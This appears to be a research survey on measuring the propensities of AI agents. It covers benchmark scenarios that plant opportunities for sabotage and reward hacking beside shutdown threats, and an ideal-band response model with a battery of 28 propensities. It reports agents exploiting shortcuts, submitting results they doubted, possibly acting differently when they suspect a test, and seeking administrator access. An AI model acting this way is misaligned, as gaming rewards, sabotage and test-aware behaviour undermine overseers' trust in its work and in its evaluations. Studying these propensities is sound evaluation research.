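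The scenarios don't show which of the seven categories tempts agents most. Each scenario pairs one threat with one opportunity in one industry, and the set doesn't include every combination. If opportunities for sabotage appeared mostly alongside shutdown threats, a high rate of sabotage could be due to either the threat or the opportunity.

### Noticing, ability and suspicion of a test

A planted opportunity measures willingness only if the agent notices it and can use it. For deliberate misconduct,

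P(exploits) = P(notices) × P(is able, if it notices) × P(does so, if it notices and is able)

Suppose two agents are both able to use a certain shortcut. The first notices it in 90% of runs and uses it in half of those, while the second notices it in half of runs and uses it in 90% of those. Both use the shortcut in 45% of runs, but the second is far more willing to use a shortcut it has noticed.

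Prasad and colleagues checked for awareness in the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of these runs, whereas Kimi K2.5 showed none in 47%. Agents that were aware of the shortcut didn't necessarily consider it wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 78% of its cases and questioned its validity in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% but submitted the result anyway. These figures exclude the runs without reward hacking, so they don't show whether agents in those runs noticed the shortcut and declined it or missed it.

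Zhang and colleagues had a judge read the agent's written reasoning in runs of both kinds and record whether it showed awareness of the threat, awareness of the opportunity, recognition that acting on it would be wrong, and a justification for the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all four criteria in 99.8% of responses and almost never misbehaved, so its low rate isn't due to missing the opportunity. GPT-5.4 mini and nano met the fewest, so their moderate rates may understate how willing they are to misbehave. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but met all four criteria in only about 30%, so in at least about a quarter of runs it misbehaved without meeting all four. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may leave out a consideration that influenced it.

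Ability is easier to check, because the evaluator can tell the agent about the shortcut in separate runs and ask the agent to use it. If the agent fails, the fact that it left the shortcut alone in the original runs reveals little about its willingness to use it. The ability to solve a task honestly can also reduce the temptation to use a shortcut. Reward hacking in the prediction tasks fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because larger datasets made an honest solution easier to find.

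An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. It might be more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because nothing real is at stake. The instructions for *BAITBENCH* begin by calling the work an experiment. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit suspicion by letting agents discover the threat and opportunity in ordinary emails and documents, without artificial urgency. This makes the scenes more believable, but agents may still have doubted them. Evaluators could measure the effect of suspicion by randomly adding signs of a test to some copies of each scenario. A change in the rate would show that suspicion matters and in which direction, but not how often agents were already suspicious in the original version.

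### A model of propensity with an ideal band

All these tests report rates, which depend on the mix of situations. The ability models used for exams avoid this by giving every question a difficulty, but they assume that more of the trait is always better. A propensity such as risk aversion can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) therefore gives each question an *ideal band*, a range of the propensity within which a subject is likely to answer correctly.

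Let θ be the subject's propensity, l and u the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The probability of a correct answer is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first σ falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the second when θ is too high. The constant a sets how sharply they fall, and the researchers increase it for narrow bands. They choose A so that P is 1 in the middle of the band, which makes P about 0.5 at the limits. If the upper limit is infinite, the second σ equals 1 and the formula becomes the Rasch equation with an adjustable slope, so ability is a special case.

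One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it has the highest average payoff, $15. The band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the basic slope set to 1, a subject whose risk aversion is −1 always chooses correctly. The probability of a correct choice falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2, where the subject usually prefers the certain $10. A subject far below −3 would gamble on the $500.

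Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to answer questions on matters one knows nothing about. A language model used the rubrics to assign a band to each of about 250 questions per propensity. The researchers estimated θ for twelve models as the value that made their answers most probable. When they instructed the models to lean one way or the other, at seven levels from −3 to +3, the estimates correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and propensity. The method can therefore detect an induced change, although the correlation for one model's introversion was only 0.12.

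They also tested whether propensities help predict which tasks a model will get right. They measured accuracy as the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen in training, adding propensities to 18 measures of the abilities a task requires raised accuracy by an average of 0.019. Predictions improved for ten of the twelve models, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0068). On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which chance could easily explain.

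These gains are small, and they don't directly validate the estimates of θ because, according to the paper, the predictor received the tasks' bands, not the model's estimated propensity. The result shows that knowing which propensities a task calls for helps to predict success. To show that θ predicts conduct, researchers would have to estimate it on one set of questions and use it to forecast how different models behave on another.

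#### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, conscientiousness, altruism and conformity. The battery has 8,376 multiple-choice questions, about 300 for each propensity, set in contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended band, and another rated the bands without seeing the intended ones.

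The two agreed on both limits for 30.5% of the questions, and came within one level on both for 83.2%. One level is a large error because each question is supposed to separate two neighbouring levels on a seven-level scale. The intended bands also all extend to one end of the scale, so no question was written to catch both too much and too little of a propensity, even though catching both was the main reason for the new formula. The agreement check does not measure any AI system's propensities, which users of the battery still have to estimate.

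Neither the formula nor the battery covers opportunities that an agent chooses. The evaluator assigns every question, and the agent has to pick one of the options. θ and the bands can supply the p's in the identity for the expected count, but the formula doesn't describe how θ affects the m's. An agent could give moderate answers to every question about power and still request administrator access for every project when free to plan its own work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, but leave that to future work.

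The formula would need a second equation to model which situations the agent enters, like the one for candidates who choose their exam questions. An evaluator could estimate this second equation by letting agents decide whether to request administrator access in some runs and granting it at random in others.
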